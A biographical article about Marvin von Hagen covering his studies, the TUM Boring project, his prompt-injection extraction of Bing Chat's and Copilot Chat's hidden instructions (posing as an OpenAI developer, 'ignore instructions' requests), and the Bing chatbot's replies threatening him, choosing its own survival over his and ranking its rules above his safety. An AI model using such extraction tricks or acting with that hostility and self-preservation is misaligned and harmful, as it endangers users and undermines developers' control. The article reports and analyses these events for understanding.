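# Marvin von Hagen: Studies, the Bing Chat Episode and Later Career

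## Studies and the tunnel-boring project before Bing Chat

Marvin von Hagen is a German technologist who became known in February 2023, when he was a 23-year-old student in Munich. He had published the hidden instructions of Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine. When he asked the chatbot about himself, its reply described him as a threat to its "security and privacy". He later co-founded The Interaction Company of California, which makes Poke, an AI agent that people use through text messages. An AI agent uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks, as well as answering questions. In July 2026, news came out that the AI company Cognition was acquiring the business.

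A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Bing Chat ran on a large language model, which predicts the next words based on huge amounts of internet text, as AI researchers explained that February in The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. A system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Prompt injection is text that makes the model disregard those instructions. It can work because the model receives the developer's and user's words as a single text, with no firm barrier between them.

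### Education and early work

Von Hagen describes his background briefly on his personal site, which he wrote during a later research stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He lists four earlier affiliations: Tesla, Sciences Po in Paris, and the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the Center for Digital Technology and Management (CDTM), both in Munich. A speaker profile at 1E9, a German technology community, lists the same four and has so much else in common with his site that the information probably came from him too. Dates and subjects have to come from other sources.

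Press reports were imprecise about what von Hagen studied. The Washington Post described him as "studying technology in Germany", while other reports called him an engineering student. An interview published by the TUM School of Management, *TUM students win Elon Musk's "Not-a-Boring Competition"* (2021), is better evidence. It predates the Bing Chat episode by more than a year and lists him as one of the school's Management & Technology students, then in the sixth semester of his bachelor's degree. The Sciences Po Alumni directory has an entry with the same career history under a longer form of his name, but it gives his studies as "Management & Computer Science", from 2018 to 2023.

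These are probably two names for one degree. TUM students can take the management and technology bachelor's with a specialization in computer science, as one graduate's academic CV at TU Dortmund shows, and the directory's wording looks like shorthand for that combination. His choice of this specialization is still an inference. He clearly belonged to the management school, and his degree had a technical component, so "engineering student" is inaccurate. The mistake is easy to make, since TUM School of Management's *Uniting Management & Technology* places the school between management, engineering and the natural sciences. A profile on hello.cv lists his qualification as a Bachelor of Science.

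Von Hagen studied at CDTM in addition to his ordinary degree. CDTM is a joint institution of TUM and Munich's other large university, the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU). Since 1998 it has taught an additional master-level programme in technology management to about 25 students a semester, according to a factsheet from CDTM (2024). The students come from different disciplines and work on projects. CDTM's *The Leading Study Program for Innovation & Entrepreneurship* lists seminars on trend research, product development and entrepreneurship, with study abroad as part of the curriculum. CDTM has a strong focus on founding companies, and the factsheet credits its roughly 1,100 alumni with more than 260 start-ups. The alumni directory lists von Hagen's time there as 2022 to 2024, so he was in the middle of the programme when he tried out Bing Chat.

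In October 2021, when the School of Management published its interview, von Hagen was about to start an exchange semester at Sciences Po, a Paris university best known for political science. The alumni directory lists him as an analytics and automation intern at Tesla in Amsterdam from December 2021 to May 2022, and the hello.cv profile also places the job in the Netherlands. Nothing listed here was training in AI research or computer security.

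### The start of TUM Boring

On his site, von Hagen calls co-founding TUM Boring his most significant project up to that time. The team was formed for the first Not-a-Boring Competition, which The Boring Company, a tunnel-construction firm founded by Elon Musk, announced in July 2020. According to TUM's press release on the final (TUM, 2021), student teams had to build their own tunnel boring machines and dig a tunnel 30 metres long and half a metre in diameter. Haokun Zheng, a computer science student who co-founded the team with von Hagen, says in *TUM Boring* that the tunnel also had to reach a depth of at least 1.5 metres and that the fastest team to complete it would win. Zheng recorded this talk the day after the final for Autodesk, a software company that sponsored the team.

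The organisers used a snail's pace as their benchmark for tunnelling speed. In TUM's *Not-a-Boring Competition* (2021), a March interview, Zheng said snails were more than ten times as fast as tunnel boring machines. He explained that tunnelling is slow because a machine has to cut soil, carry it away and put in the tunnel wall all at once, in a cramped space, without letting the ground above rise or sink. Soil also differs from site to site. In a later talk, he said a snail covers three metres a minute and an industrial machine needs five to eight hours for one metre. He must have meant three metres an hour, which would make the snail 15 to 24 times as fast as the machine, in line with the interview. Three metres a minute would make it about a thousand times as fast.

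Some of the group had been digging before there was a competition to enter. Kilian Schmid, later one of the project leaders, had long been interested in tunnel boring. According to a TUM news item from February 2021, the core team first experimented with a small home-made machine, the "Smōl TBM", in 2019. The prototype dug its first tunnel in early October 2020. Zheng gives the length as two metres, but places the work in July and August. It is unclear whether von Hagen took part in the 2019 garden experiments; his own account starts in July 2020.

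The group had about ten students that July, Zheng told Fisher (2021) in *Not-a-Boring Competition Winner TUM Boring*, an interview for Autodesk's blog. About 50 more joined shortly after the prototype dug its first tunnel. Von Hagen writes that he recruited 65 students, while TUM gives the number as 60 and Zheng as "over 60". People joining and leaving could explain the difference. The members came from 16 faculties and 16 countries. Erik Mahler, who studied business at LMU and technology management at CDTM, told the news site Munich Startup that many were from LMU or Hochschule München, the city's university of applied sciences, rather than TUM. Because of the pandemic, most members got to know each other on video calls.

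### Von Hagen's part in it

Von Hagen, Zheng, Max Herbst, Kilian Schmid and Elias Schmid led the team. A photograph that Andreas Heddergott (2021) took for the university in February 2021 shows all five presenting the prototype to TUM's president, Thomas Hofmann. TUM's press release on the final calls von Hagen co-founder and project lead, the title he uses himself.

Von Hagen paused his studies for a year to lead the non-technical half of the project, from recruiting to dividing up tasks and responsibilities. In the School of Management interview, he and his fellow student Louis Jabbour described their tasks as "basically everything but the actual development" of the machine. His site describes a journey from recruiting students to designing and constructing a machine, but the design and construction were the team's work. He already had some organisational experience from TUM Hyperloop,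 a student team that built pods for high-speed travel through tubes in a partial vacuum and won all four of Musk's earlier pod competitions. He had worked with the team for his degree's project study, a cross between a bachelor's thesis and an internship. He and Jabbour said that this experience helped most with structuring such a large student team.

Raising money was the hardest part. The team needed sponsors to pay for a machine but could not attract them without a machine to show. Many companies also cited the pandemic when declining. Jabbour coordinated cold calls and emails to more than 500 firms. The first sponsors signed on by the end of 2020, and others were easier to recruit once the team had photographs of real hardware. Over 80 companies eventually gave money or goods. Mahler put the cost of the machine in the high six figures. TUM also contributed funds, and the team ran a crowdfunding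 campaign among friends, relatives and enthusiasts.

It is less clear how much the members gave up for this. Zheng told Fisher about working 60 to 80 hours a week for more than a year, and said in his talk that all 60 people worked full-time and set their studies aside. But he also said in the talk that activity in the team's design software fell during the exams of February and March 2021, so at least some members were still taking exams. Von Hagen's year off is better documented than most other members' time away from their studies.

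### How the machine dug

The finished machine weighed 22 tonnes and sat inside a 12-metre shipping container, so the team could send it to America whole by sea. The students chose a method called pipe jacking for its speed. Many tunnel boring machines build the tunnel wall piece by piece as they advance. In pipe jacking, finished steel pipes form the wall, and a press at the starting point pushes them into the ground one after another behind the cutting head.

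According to Zheng's talk, an electrically driven cutterhead at the front turned at 30 revolutions a minute and scraped off the soil, which fell into a chamber behind it. An auger, a large rotating screw, lifted the soil onto a conveyor belt. More belts carried it back through the pipes and the container and dumped it outside. The team expected dry belts that filled most of the pipe's width to move more material than the method used by other machines, which mix the soil with fluid and carry it off wet.

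Two hydraulic clamps in the container gripped the pipe and pushed it forward, each with a force of up to 50 tonnes. While one clamp pushed, the other slid back and gripped the pipe again before the first reached the end of its stroke, so the pipe never had to stop. When a whole pipe had gone into the ground, a revolving magazine turned 90 degrees to line up the next one. Four pipes totalled 32 metres, a little more than the task required.

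In theory, the clamps could advance one metre a minute, and the belts could carry eight kilograms of soil a second. These rates are compatible, because a metre of tunnel half a metre wide holds about 0.2 cubic metres of ground, or somewhat under 400 kilograms, which the belts could clear in just under a minute. At that pace, the whole tunnel would have taken half an hour, not counting pipe changes.

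The team worked on the design until about February 2021. The Boring Company accepted them for the final based on the design, before the machine was built. The students then assembled it in a hall lent by a sponsor, working in shifts of no more than 20 people. From May they tested it in a gravel pit north of Munich, where they packed down soil and gravel to imitate the ground in Nevada and completed a 30-metre tunnel. The machine then travelled by sea for four weeks to Houston, where the students had two weeks to upgrade it and rehearse the procedure without soil.

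### The final in Las Vegas

About 400 teams submitted concepts, and The Boring Company picked 12. Eight of them came to Las Vegas for the final on 12 September 2021, and only two passed the safety inspection for the full 30-metre course.

TUM Boring dug 22 metres. The other qualifier, Swissloop Tunneling from ETH Zurich, dug more than 18 metres with a far smaller machine, seven metres long and weighing 2.5 tonnes, according to figures in the ETH Board's *ETH students place second in tunnelling competition*. The remaining six teams could only demonstrate their technology over a few metres. MIT's team got the farthest of the six, at three metres. TUM's release does not give individual distances for the other five.

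No team finished the tunnel. Zheng said in his talk that the machine got through 30 metres, but he was speaking from a hotel room a day after the event, and TUM's figure of 22 metres agrees with the Swiss statement that neither machine dug the full length. Mahler said the Munich team would have liked to bore to the end but was not allowed to, and that by then it was clear no other team would overtake them. As Zheng stated the rule, the fastest team to complete the tunnel would win. Since no team completed it, the Munich team won with the longest tunnel. It also took the prize for the best navigation system. Swissloop came second and won the award for innovation and design.

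TUM's release did not give the machine's speed, because evaluating the data would take several more days. Zheng estimated that the digging took around six hours, in hard ground and with conveyor belts that clogged. Over 22 metres, that is roughly 3.7 metres an hour, slightly faster than a snail's three metres an hour but far slower than the metre a minute that the clamps could deliver. The figure depends on one tired participant's estimate of the time.

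TUM Boring won by less than four metres over the only other team that the organisers allowed to dig the course, a narrower win than the one-line version in speaker profiles suggests. In October 2021, von Hagen and Jabbour said they were moving on from the project but would offer help and advice to a second generation. Autodesk's *TUM Boring Student Tunneling Team Wins Second Straight Not-a-Boring Competition* reports that the next team also won the second competition, in Bastrop, Texas, on 1 April 2023.

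## How he tested Bing Chat and what it said about him

Microsoft presented Bing Chat on Tuesday, 7 February 2023, and opened it to a limited group of early testers. By Thursday, two students, Kevin Liu and von Hagen, had separately got it to print its system prompt. Liu, who studied computer science at Stanford, was first. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) dates his success to Wednesday, 8 February, and von Hagen's to the following day. Know Your Meme's *Bing Chat / Hi Sydney* shows Liu's Twitter post with a time stamp of 9 February, probably because of the time difference with California. The post had more than two million views within five days.

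### Two copies of one list

Both students used prompt injection. Liu told the model to ignore its instructions and repeat the text above the conversation. Von Hagen asked for the document while posing as a developer at OpenAI, the company that supplied the model, which could not check his identity.

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) printed von Hagen's copy of the list in full. The first rules gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. According to the list, replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and the chatbot could run up to three web searches per turn. Its built-in knowledge ended sometime in 2021, and its actions were "limited to the chat box". Under the last rule, all the others were confidential and permanent.

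Liu's copy alone did not prove much. Language models often invent plausible text, which researchers call hallucination, and a list of rules for a chatbot is easy to invent. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that everything Liu had found might be hallucinated or out of date. If the model had invented the rules, a different request from a different person should have produced different ones. It produced effectively the same rules, so both copies probably came from a text the model had been given.

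The match could also have come from a web search, since Bing Chat could search the web and Liu's list was already online when von Hagen made his attempt. He had asked for the document without a web search, but that did not guarantee that Bing Chat wouldn't search. A commenter on the forum LessWrong later reported reproducing the text many times without a search, and could not find the full version on the indexed web.

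On 14 February, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed to The Verge that the prompt Liu had revealed was genuine and called it "part of an evolving list of controls". She also said that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat experiment, as BGR, a technology news site, reported.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in a LessWrong comment that the leaks were partly invented and incomplete. A Microsoft manager had said that they left out the prompt's sample dialogues, and some supposed commands for updating or deleting things looked invented. Von Hagen had also posted "possible commands" for controlling the chatbot, which deserve the same suspicion. Another commenter replied that partly invented leaks are still useful, since one can ask the chatbot for its prompt in several ways and see which parts stay the same.

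### The exchange of 14 February

Five days after posting the list, von Hagen was joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. So he gave Bing Chat his name and asked what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. He also asked whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or to avoid harming him.

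Willison's post has the fullest transcript. The chatbot searched separately for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat". It then correctly identified him as a student at TUM and CDTM and a co-founder of TUM Boring, with 503 followers on Twitter. It also mentioned his post about its rules and the commands he said he had found.

Bing Chat then described von Hagen as curious and intelligent, "but also a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It accused him of hacking the system through prompt injection and said he might have malicious intentions. In reply to his last question, it said, "My rules are more important than not harming you", and explained that the rules defined its identity and purpose. It added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison used as his headline, and warned that it would report von Hagen to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The message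 ended with thanks and a smiling emoji.

Some of this is less sinister when compared with the leaked list. Bing Chat made a second exception to its promise not to harm him, for requests for harmful content. It said it would then do the task with a disclaimer, summarise the search results harmlessly, or do a similar but harmless task. These three options come almost word for word from the prompt's safety section, which is also the source of the next sentence, about not writing creative content for influential politicians. Von Hagen had asked about harm to himself, and much of the answer repeated policy on harmful requests. The ranking of rules above his safety does not come from the list, but his question had asked Bing Chat to choose between the two.

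TIME quotes a different answer from the same day, which calls him "talented, curious and adventurous" but also a threat to the chatbot's "integrity and confidentiality". It is slightly more conciliatory: "I respect your achievements and interests". The two versions are compatible, since von Hagen shared two screenshots, as BGR's *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user* notes, and his post that day combined phrases from both. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different wording each time.

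*Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, Tangermann's 15 February article for the news site Futurism, describes a third version, which contains the best-known line about survival. In this version, the chatbot called von Hagen a threat to "my security and privacy", wording that The Washington Post also used. When he asked whether his survival mattered more than the chatbot's, it answered that if it had to choose, "I would probably choose my own". A longer form of the reply, in an excerpt from the Futurism article, gives "a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat" as the reason. The exchange probably came from a follow-up conversation, because neither the question nor the wording appears in the earlier transcript. Von Hagen posted a video of it as evidence.

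The record of all these exchanges comes from von Hagen himself. Screenshots are easy to fake, and Willison considered whether other users had faked the strange conversations they were posting. He thought the conversations were real because they resembled one another so closely.

### How his own posts got into the answer

Bing Chat's built-in knowledge ended in 2021, so a post from February 2023 could only have come from its web search. When a user asks for information, the model writes a search query, the search engine returns text from web pages, and the software adds that text to what the model reads before it answers. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) calls an answer "grounded" if such sources support what it states.

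When the model began its reply to von Hagen, it had at least three things to work from: a set of rules labeled confidential, search results in which he announced that he had published them, and a question about whether the model would harm him to protect those rules. A reply that treats him as an intruder is a natural continuation of that text. The model did not need to remember the conversation of 9 February to produce it, and Bing Chat did not carry conversations over between sessions.

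Other users' experiences support this explanation. On 13 February, the day before von Hagen's exchange, a Reddit user called mirobin had the chatbot read an article about Liu's attack. Ars Technica (2023) reported that it became very hostile and eventually ended the conversation, although mirobin was only asking about the attack. Another Futurism article reported that when Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware later asked the chatbot about its opponents, it named von Hagen and Liu as possible targets for a lawsuit or retaliation, though neither of them was in that conversation. A personal grudge would be a poor explanation for these accusations, since anyone could bring them up with the right search.

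Gwern pointed out that the web can serve as an external memory for a system that has none of its own. The chatbot could later find screenshots and news reports about Sydney and build on them in new answers, so von Hagen's posts about the first hostile answer could become material for the next one.

### The exchange that Toby Ord shared

A separate, longer conversation became news a week later. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, posted it on Twitter and wrote that he was shocked. Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* (2023) reported it on 21 February, but the conversation may have taken place some days earlier.

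It began in the same way, with von Hagen introducing himself and asking for an honest opinion. This time the chatbot also mentioned his internship at Tesla and named Liu as his accomplice: "You and Kevin Liu hacked my prompt". After some questions about hacking, it warned of legal consequences. Von Hagen told it that it was bluffing and could do nothing to him. The chatbot replied that it could report his IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and location to the authorities, publish personal information and "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree".

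The chatbot made these threats, the most specific in any of his published exchanges, after he dared it to. Its hostile reply on 14 February came without a dare, although his question had raised the subject of harm.

### What von Hagen said about the risk

Von Hagen first commented publicly in a lighthearted post on 14 February. He wrote that Sydney had found out he had published "her rules" and "is not pleased", then included three quotations from its replies. The post got more than 4,000 likes.

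He was more serious with TIME. He said he did not feel personally at risk, because the tool's capabilities were limited, but he worried about later systems. "I’m scared in the long term", he said. If AI became able to harm him, "not only I have a problem, but humanity has a problem". He said people had been warning about such dangers for some time, but many others had attributed the warnings to too much science fiction. "Now it’s part of a consumer product, more people are noticing", he said. He hoped his experience would draw attention to the risk of systems that were powerful but not benevolent, and to the work of aligning AI with human values.

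The Washington Post article *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), which other papers ran under a different headline, opened with his exchange. It did not quote him on the risk and left that assessment to researchers. The evidence for his view of the danger in February 2023 therefore comes mostly from a few fairly careful sentences in one magazine. He did not claim that Bing Chat was conscious or that it could carry out its threats.

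### Story or warning

Most of the researchers in The Washington Post's article thought the chatbot was imitating conversation. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, called it "autocomplete on steroids". Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, attributed its manner to the huge amounts of online conversation in its training data. AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* compares the process to improvised theatre, where an actor accepts and builds on whatever premise a partner offers. On this reading, von Hagen supplied a scene with a hacker and a machine with secrets, and the model played the part of the machine. Willison suspected the model had absorbed too much bad science fiction.

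This explains the content of the replies well, but it explains less well why Bing Chat was so much worse than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022 and which also predicts the next words. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Gwern independently suspected that Bing Chat used a newer model, an early GPT-4, released in a hurry without this training, and later added that the suspicion had proved correct. Gwern also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the integration without more training.

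Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put von Hagen's case first in a list of examples titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). A system is misaligned if it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users want, whether or not there is any feeling behind its words. Microsoft had set out to build a helpful search assistant, but Bing Chat was threatening people. Hubinger worried that such failures might be harder to train out of more capable models. The examples could not establish that, since nobody outside the companies knew how they had trained Bing Chat.

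Bing Chat could run searches and write text in a window, but there is no sign that it could carry out its threats by contacting the police, a university or an employer. *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the case that the episode was useful because the system lacked the functions to hurt anyone, but one could easily imagine it doing so if it had them. In TIME, Connor Leahy, who headed the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" and "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous".

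A model that is only continuing a story could still carry out a threat if it had access to an email account, because it would send a message by writing text, just as it replies to a user. If a threat is the most likely continuation of a scene, carrying it out may be the likely next step, and software that executes the model's output would turn the story into an action. So one can accept Marcus's description of how the system works and still share von Hagen's concern about what comes later. This doesn't show that Bing Chat would have reported him if it had had an email account. Its replies were inconsistent from one conversation to the next, and no one tested what it would do with real tools.

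Gwern later objected to the whole idea of a warning shot. By definition, nothing terrible happens in one, so people who are not already worried can dismiss it as a minor bug that the company fixed. Readers could dismiss von Hagen's exchange in a similar way, because Microsoft changed the product within days.

### Microsoft's response

On 15 February, Microsoft published its first explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give answers outside its "designed tone", and that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said that the chatbot sometimes picked up the user's tone, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing*. Frank Shaw, a spokesman, told The Washington Post that an update on 16 February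 was meant to improve long conversations, and that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

On 17 February, Microsoft capped use at five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

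The five-turn cap would not have prevented the reply of 14 February in which the chatbot ranked the rules above von Hagen's safety. That reply opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the system prompt reserved for the beginning of a conversation, so it was almost certainly the chatbot's first answer. The cap would have done more against an exchange like the one Ord shared, where the threats grew worse as the conversation went on.

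Willison noted on 17 February that Bing had also begun to answer attempts to discuss its own AI with a stock refusal to continue the conversation. A question like von Hagen's, about the chatbot's rules and its opinion of the person who had leaked them, would probably have got the same response.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed the company's diagnosis, telling the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone. *AI #1*, a newsletter roundup from that February, reproduced his remarks. He had told The Washington Post that releasing the chatbot so quickly was irresponsible because it sometimes defamed real people. *AI #1* also criticized the cap on practical grounds, saying that people doing research would lose the thread and have to start again every five messages.

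Testers also asked for longer chats. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, the company soon allowed six turns per session and 60 per day, planned to raise the daily limit to 100, and announced a test of a setting that would let users choose the chatbot's tone. On 27 February, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi defended the release in an NPR report carried by WFAE (2023). He said that the alarming conversations were "literally a handful of examples out of many, many thousands" and that the preview had reached a million testers. Microsoft had expected to find some cases where things went wrong.

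## Talks, the MIT research stay and the paper on AI audits

For much of 2023, the German media knew von Hagen as the student a chatbot had threatened. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a national newspaper based in Munich, ran the headline "Der Mann, der KI wütend machte" (the man who made AI angry). The coverage he has collected also includes reports by the broadcasters BR24, Sat.1 and Tagesschau24, the television magazines *Galileo* and *quer*, and *11KM*, a podcast from the public broadcasting network ARD.

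He may not have spoken to every outlet in that collection. It includes a WIRED article arguing that Sydney should not frighten anyone and a Financial Times article about exaggerated claims for AI, and both look like general commentary. His speaker profile at 1E9 lists interviews with TIME, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. It also mentions his "work with LLMs" (large language models) and says the prompt injection part earned international recognition.

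In July 2023, five months after the Bing episode, the programme of 1E9's Festival der Zukunft (festival of the future) listed him for a 20-minute talk in English. According to the abstract in 1E9's *Who is GPT-4?* (2023), he planned to cover efforts to understand and govern the behaviour of language models, and why AI researchers consider their own work an existential risk to humanity. The abstract attributes this view to AI researchers in general, although some rejected it in 2023.

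The abstract names three concepts that people were using at the time to explain how a polite assistant could turn into Sydney. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped this training. The second is the Waluigi effect, the conjecture that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. It is named after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. The third is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In a popular joke among AI researchers, the monster stands for the raw language model, and the smiling mask it wears stands for the training on human ratings.

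### A second system prompt

In May 2023, von Hagen extracted the instructions of another Microsoft product, GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant from the company's code-hosting subsidiary, GitHub. Willison (2023), in *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, credited him on 12 May with getting it to print its system prompt. As in February, he posed as an OpenAI developer. The rules he obtained included one against disclosing them.

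The LessWrong post *Microsoft GitHub Copilot Chat's confidential system prompt* gives the text. The assistant had to refuse to discuss its opinions, its rules, or "life, existence or sentience", refuse to argue with the user, and end the conversation if they disagreed. Its answers could not be "accusing, rude, controversial or defensive". Bing Chat had done most of these things in its exchanges with von Hagen. Microsoft probably wrote the rules with that experience in mind, though the resemblance is the only evidence. The LessWrong text may be von Hagen's own copy, so it does not corroborate his find as Liu's list had corroborated the Bing rules.

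After the leak, Willison advised developers not to bother keeping such prompts secret, because the attempt only adds embarrassment when the prompt gets out. Microsoft later gave up the secrecy in this case. By 30 June 2025, anyone could download the code of Copilot Chat, including its prompts, and Willison (2025) was reading through it with the help of another company's AI model.

### The stay at MIT

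Von Hagen's 1E9 profile, which mentions the TIME interview and so dates from after the Bing episode, calls him an "incoming" visiting graduate researcher at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence (MIT CCI). The July 2023 festival programme already lists MIT CCI as his affiliation. The profile was probably prepared for the festival, in which case he was using the affiliation before he started at MIT. He later wrote on his own site that he was "currently studying" at MIT during a one-year research stay sponsored by MIT CCI, and a January 2024 paper also lists him under MIT. The stay therefore probably ran from the second half of 2023 into 2024, but no source gives exact dates.

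The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence studies how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. According to the 1E9 profile, von Hagen's visit focused on collective intelligence, but the profile doesn't name a project.

His title most likely corresponds to MIT's visiting student status. MIT's *5.5 Visiting Students*, whose rules date from November 2021, defines a visiting student as someone pursuing a degree at another university whom an MIT department, laboratory or center has invited to do research. A dean has to approve the visit. Visiting students register for a research subject, worth 40 units in a regular term, and receive the grade "VIS" when they complete it. The units cannot count towards a later MIT degree, and visiting students may not take other courses for credit. The host group may pay a visiting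 student for work, so "sponsored" could mean that MIT CCI paid von Hagen or only that it invited him.

MIT's *Exchange, Special, & Visiting Students* explains that regular graduate students, by contrast, enrol in a degree programme and have to meet its requirements. Visitors cannot apply centrally and need an invitation from a faculty member. The profile on hello.cv fits this reading, since it lists MIT under education without a degree, next to a bachelor's from TUM and an honours degree from CDTM. Von Hagen therefore "studied at MIT" only in a loose sense, and it would be wrong to call him an "MIT graduate".

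According to Sciences Po Alumni, his TUM degree ended in 2023 and his time at CDTM in 2024. MIT requires visiting students to be working towards a degree elsewhere, and it is unclear which enrolment met that condition after he finished his bachelor's.

### A paper with 21 authors

The one publication on his hello.cv profile, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, appeared during this period. It argues that outside auditors need to see much more of an AI system than its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues released the paper in January 2024 and presented it that June in Rio de Janeiro at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

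The paper has 21 authors, with von Hagen listed thirteenth. Stephen Casper of MIT, the lead author, and Carson Ezell of Harvard were its central writers and organisers. Von Hagen and Silas Alberti of Stanford worked mainly on a short section about existing audits and an appendix on the reasons for external ones. The paper's argument is therefore a shared position, and other authors contributed most of the technical case for wider access.

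In the paper, an AI audit is a structured evaluation to identify risks and check how well a system meets set criteria. Governments had begun to rely on audits by then. New York City, for example, required bias audits of software used in hiring decisions. But calls for audits often did not specify how much of a system auditors should be allowed to see.

The section that von Hagen and Alberti worked on describes practice as of January 2024, when there were no widely adopted norms. Developers mostly evaluated their own unreleased or proprietary models and chose which methods and results to publish. Some invited outside auditors, but as far as the public knew, those auditors could only query the model and read limited documentation, such as model cards, which summarise a model's design and intended use.

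### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues call forms of access between these two grey-box access, where an auditor might, for example, see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words but not its weights. They also coined the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how developers built and deployed a system, including its training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

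They illustrate the difference between the first two with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same question as a self-described conservative and as a self-described liberal, then compare the replies. If they differ suspiciously, the auditor has found the problem. If they match, the auditor has learned only about those questions, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

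With white-box access, the auditor can record the model's activations in many such conversations and train a second, simpler program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't have that information to act on, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of matching replies. But the program may also fail because it is too simple to find information that the model does use. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the user's politics, but the model may still not pander to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

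Developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, but the knowledge can remain in the weights. Auditors can also test for this by fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples and checking whether the ability comes back. In several studies the paper cites, such fine-tuning undid a language model's safety measures almost completely. The result matters most for models whose weights are public or that customers can fine-tune, because anyone with bad intentions could do the same.

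Searching the training data is the clearest example of outside-the-box access. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, and separately a researcher named Thiel, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. Questioning a finished model might reveal some effects of such material but would be a poor way to trace them to their source.

Von Hagen's probing of Bing Chat was uninvited black-box testing, and it had the limits that the paper describes. He could not tell from the output alone whether the leaked rules were real, and nobody outside the companies could determine how much of the hostility came from the model's training, the system prompt or the search results. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. Asking the chatbot would not have helped much, because the reasons that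 language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

### How much black-box tests can do

The case against black-box testing is weaker for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, than for explanations. With white-box access, a program can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use this to search for harmful prompts. These often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. But researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023, on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor with only black-box access can do the same. Casper and colleagues also concede that prompts written by people were among the most effective attacks on language models.

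Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because documents about a system may not match how it behaves, while its outputs are direct evidence about the system itself. Black-box tests also work whatever the system's internal design, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk than deeper access. This position is compatible with the earlier paper's, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, and the later one leaves open which situations call for stronger access.

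### The objection about leaks

A developer can object that auditors with wider access might leak its models or trade secrets. A leak could harm the public as well as the company, since others could misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, which they claim can reduce the risk to about the level of common existing practices.

The technical safeguard keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors submit procedures, and the server runs them and returns the results. They could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model before running them on the real one. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to reveal much, but some calculations based on the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them. The paper therefore proposes a procedure for settling disputes over individual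 requests and calls the design of such an interface an open research problem.

Where auditors need unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room at the company. The paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Its legal model is financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality and the law limits their conflicts of interest. The paper adds that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

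This answer makes secure audits plausible but does not show how safe they would be. The paper reports no measured leak rates, and auditors would add to the number of people with access, so the total risk could rise even if each auditor were as trustworthy as an employee. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a model's weights are a file that someone could copy. The paper itself expresses doubt that companies could enforce rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on their own staff without outside legal backing.

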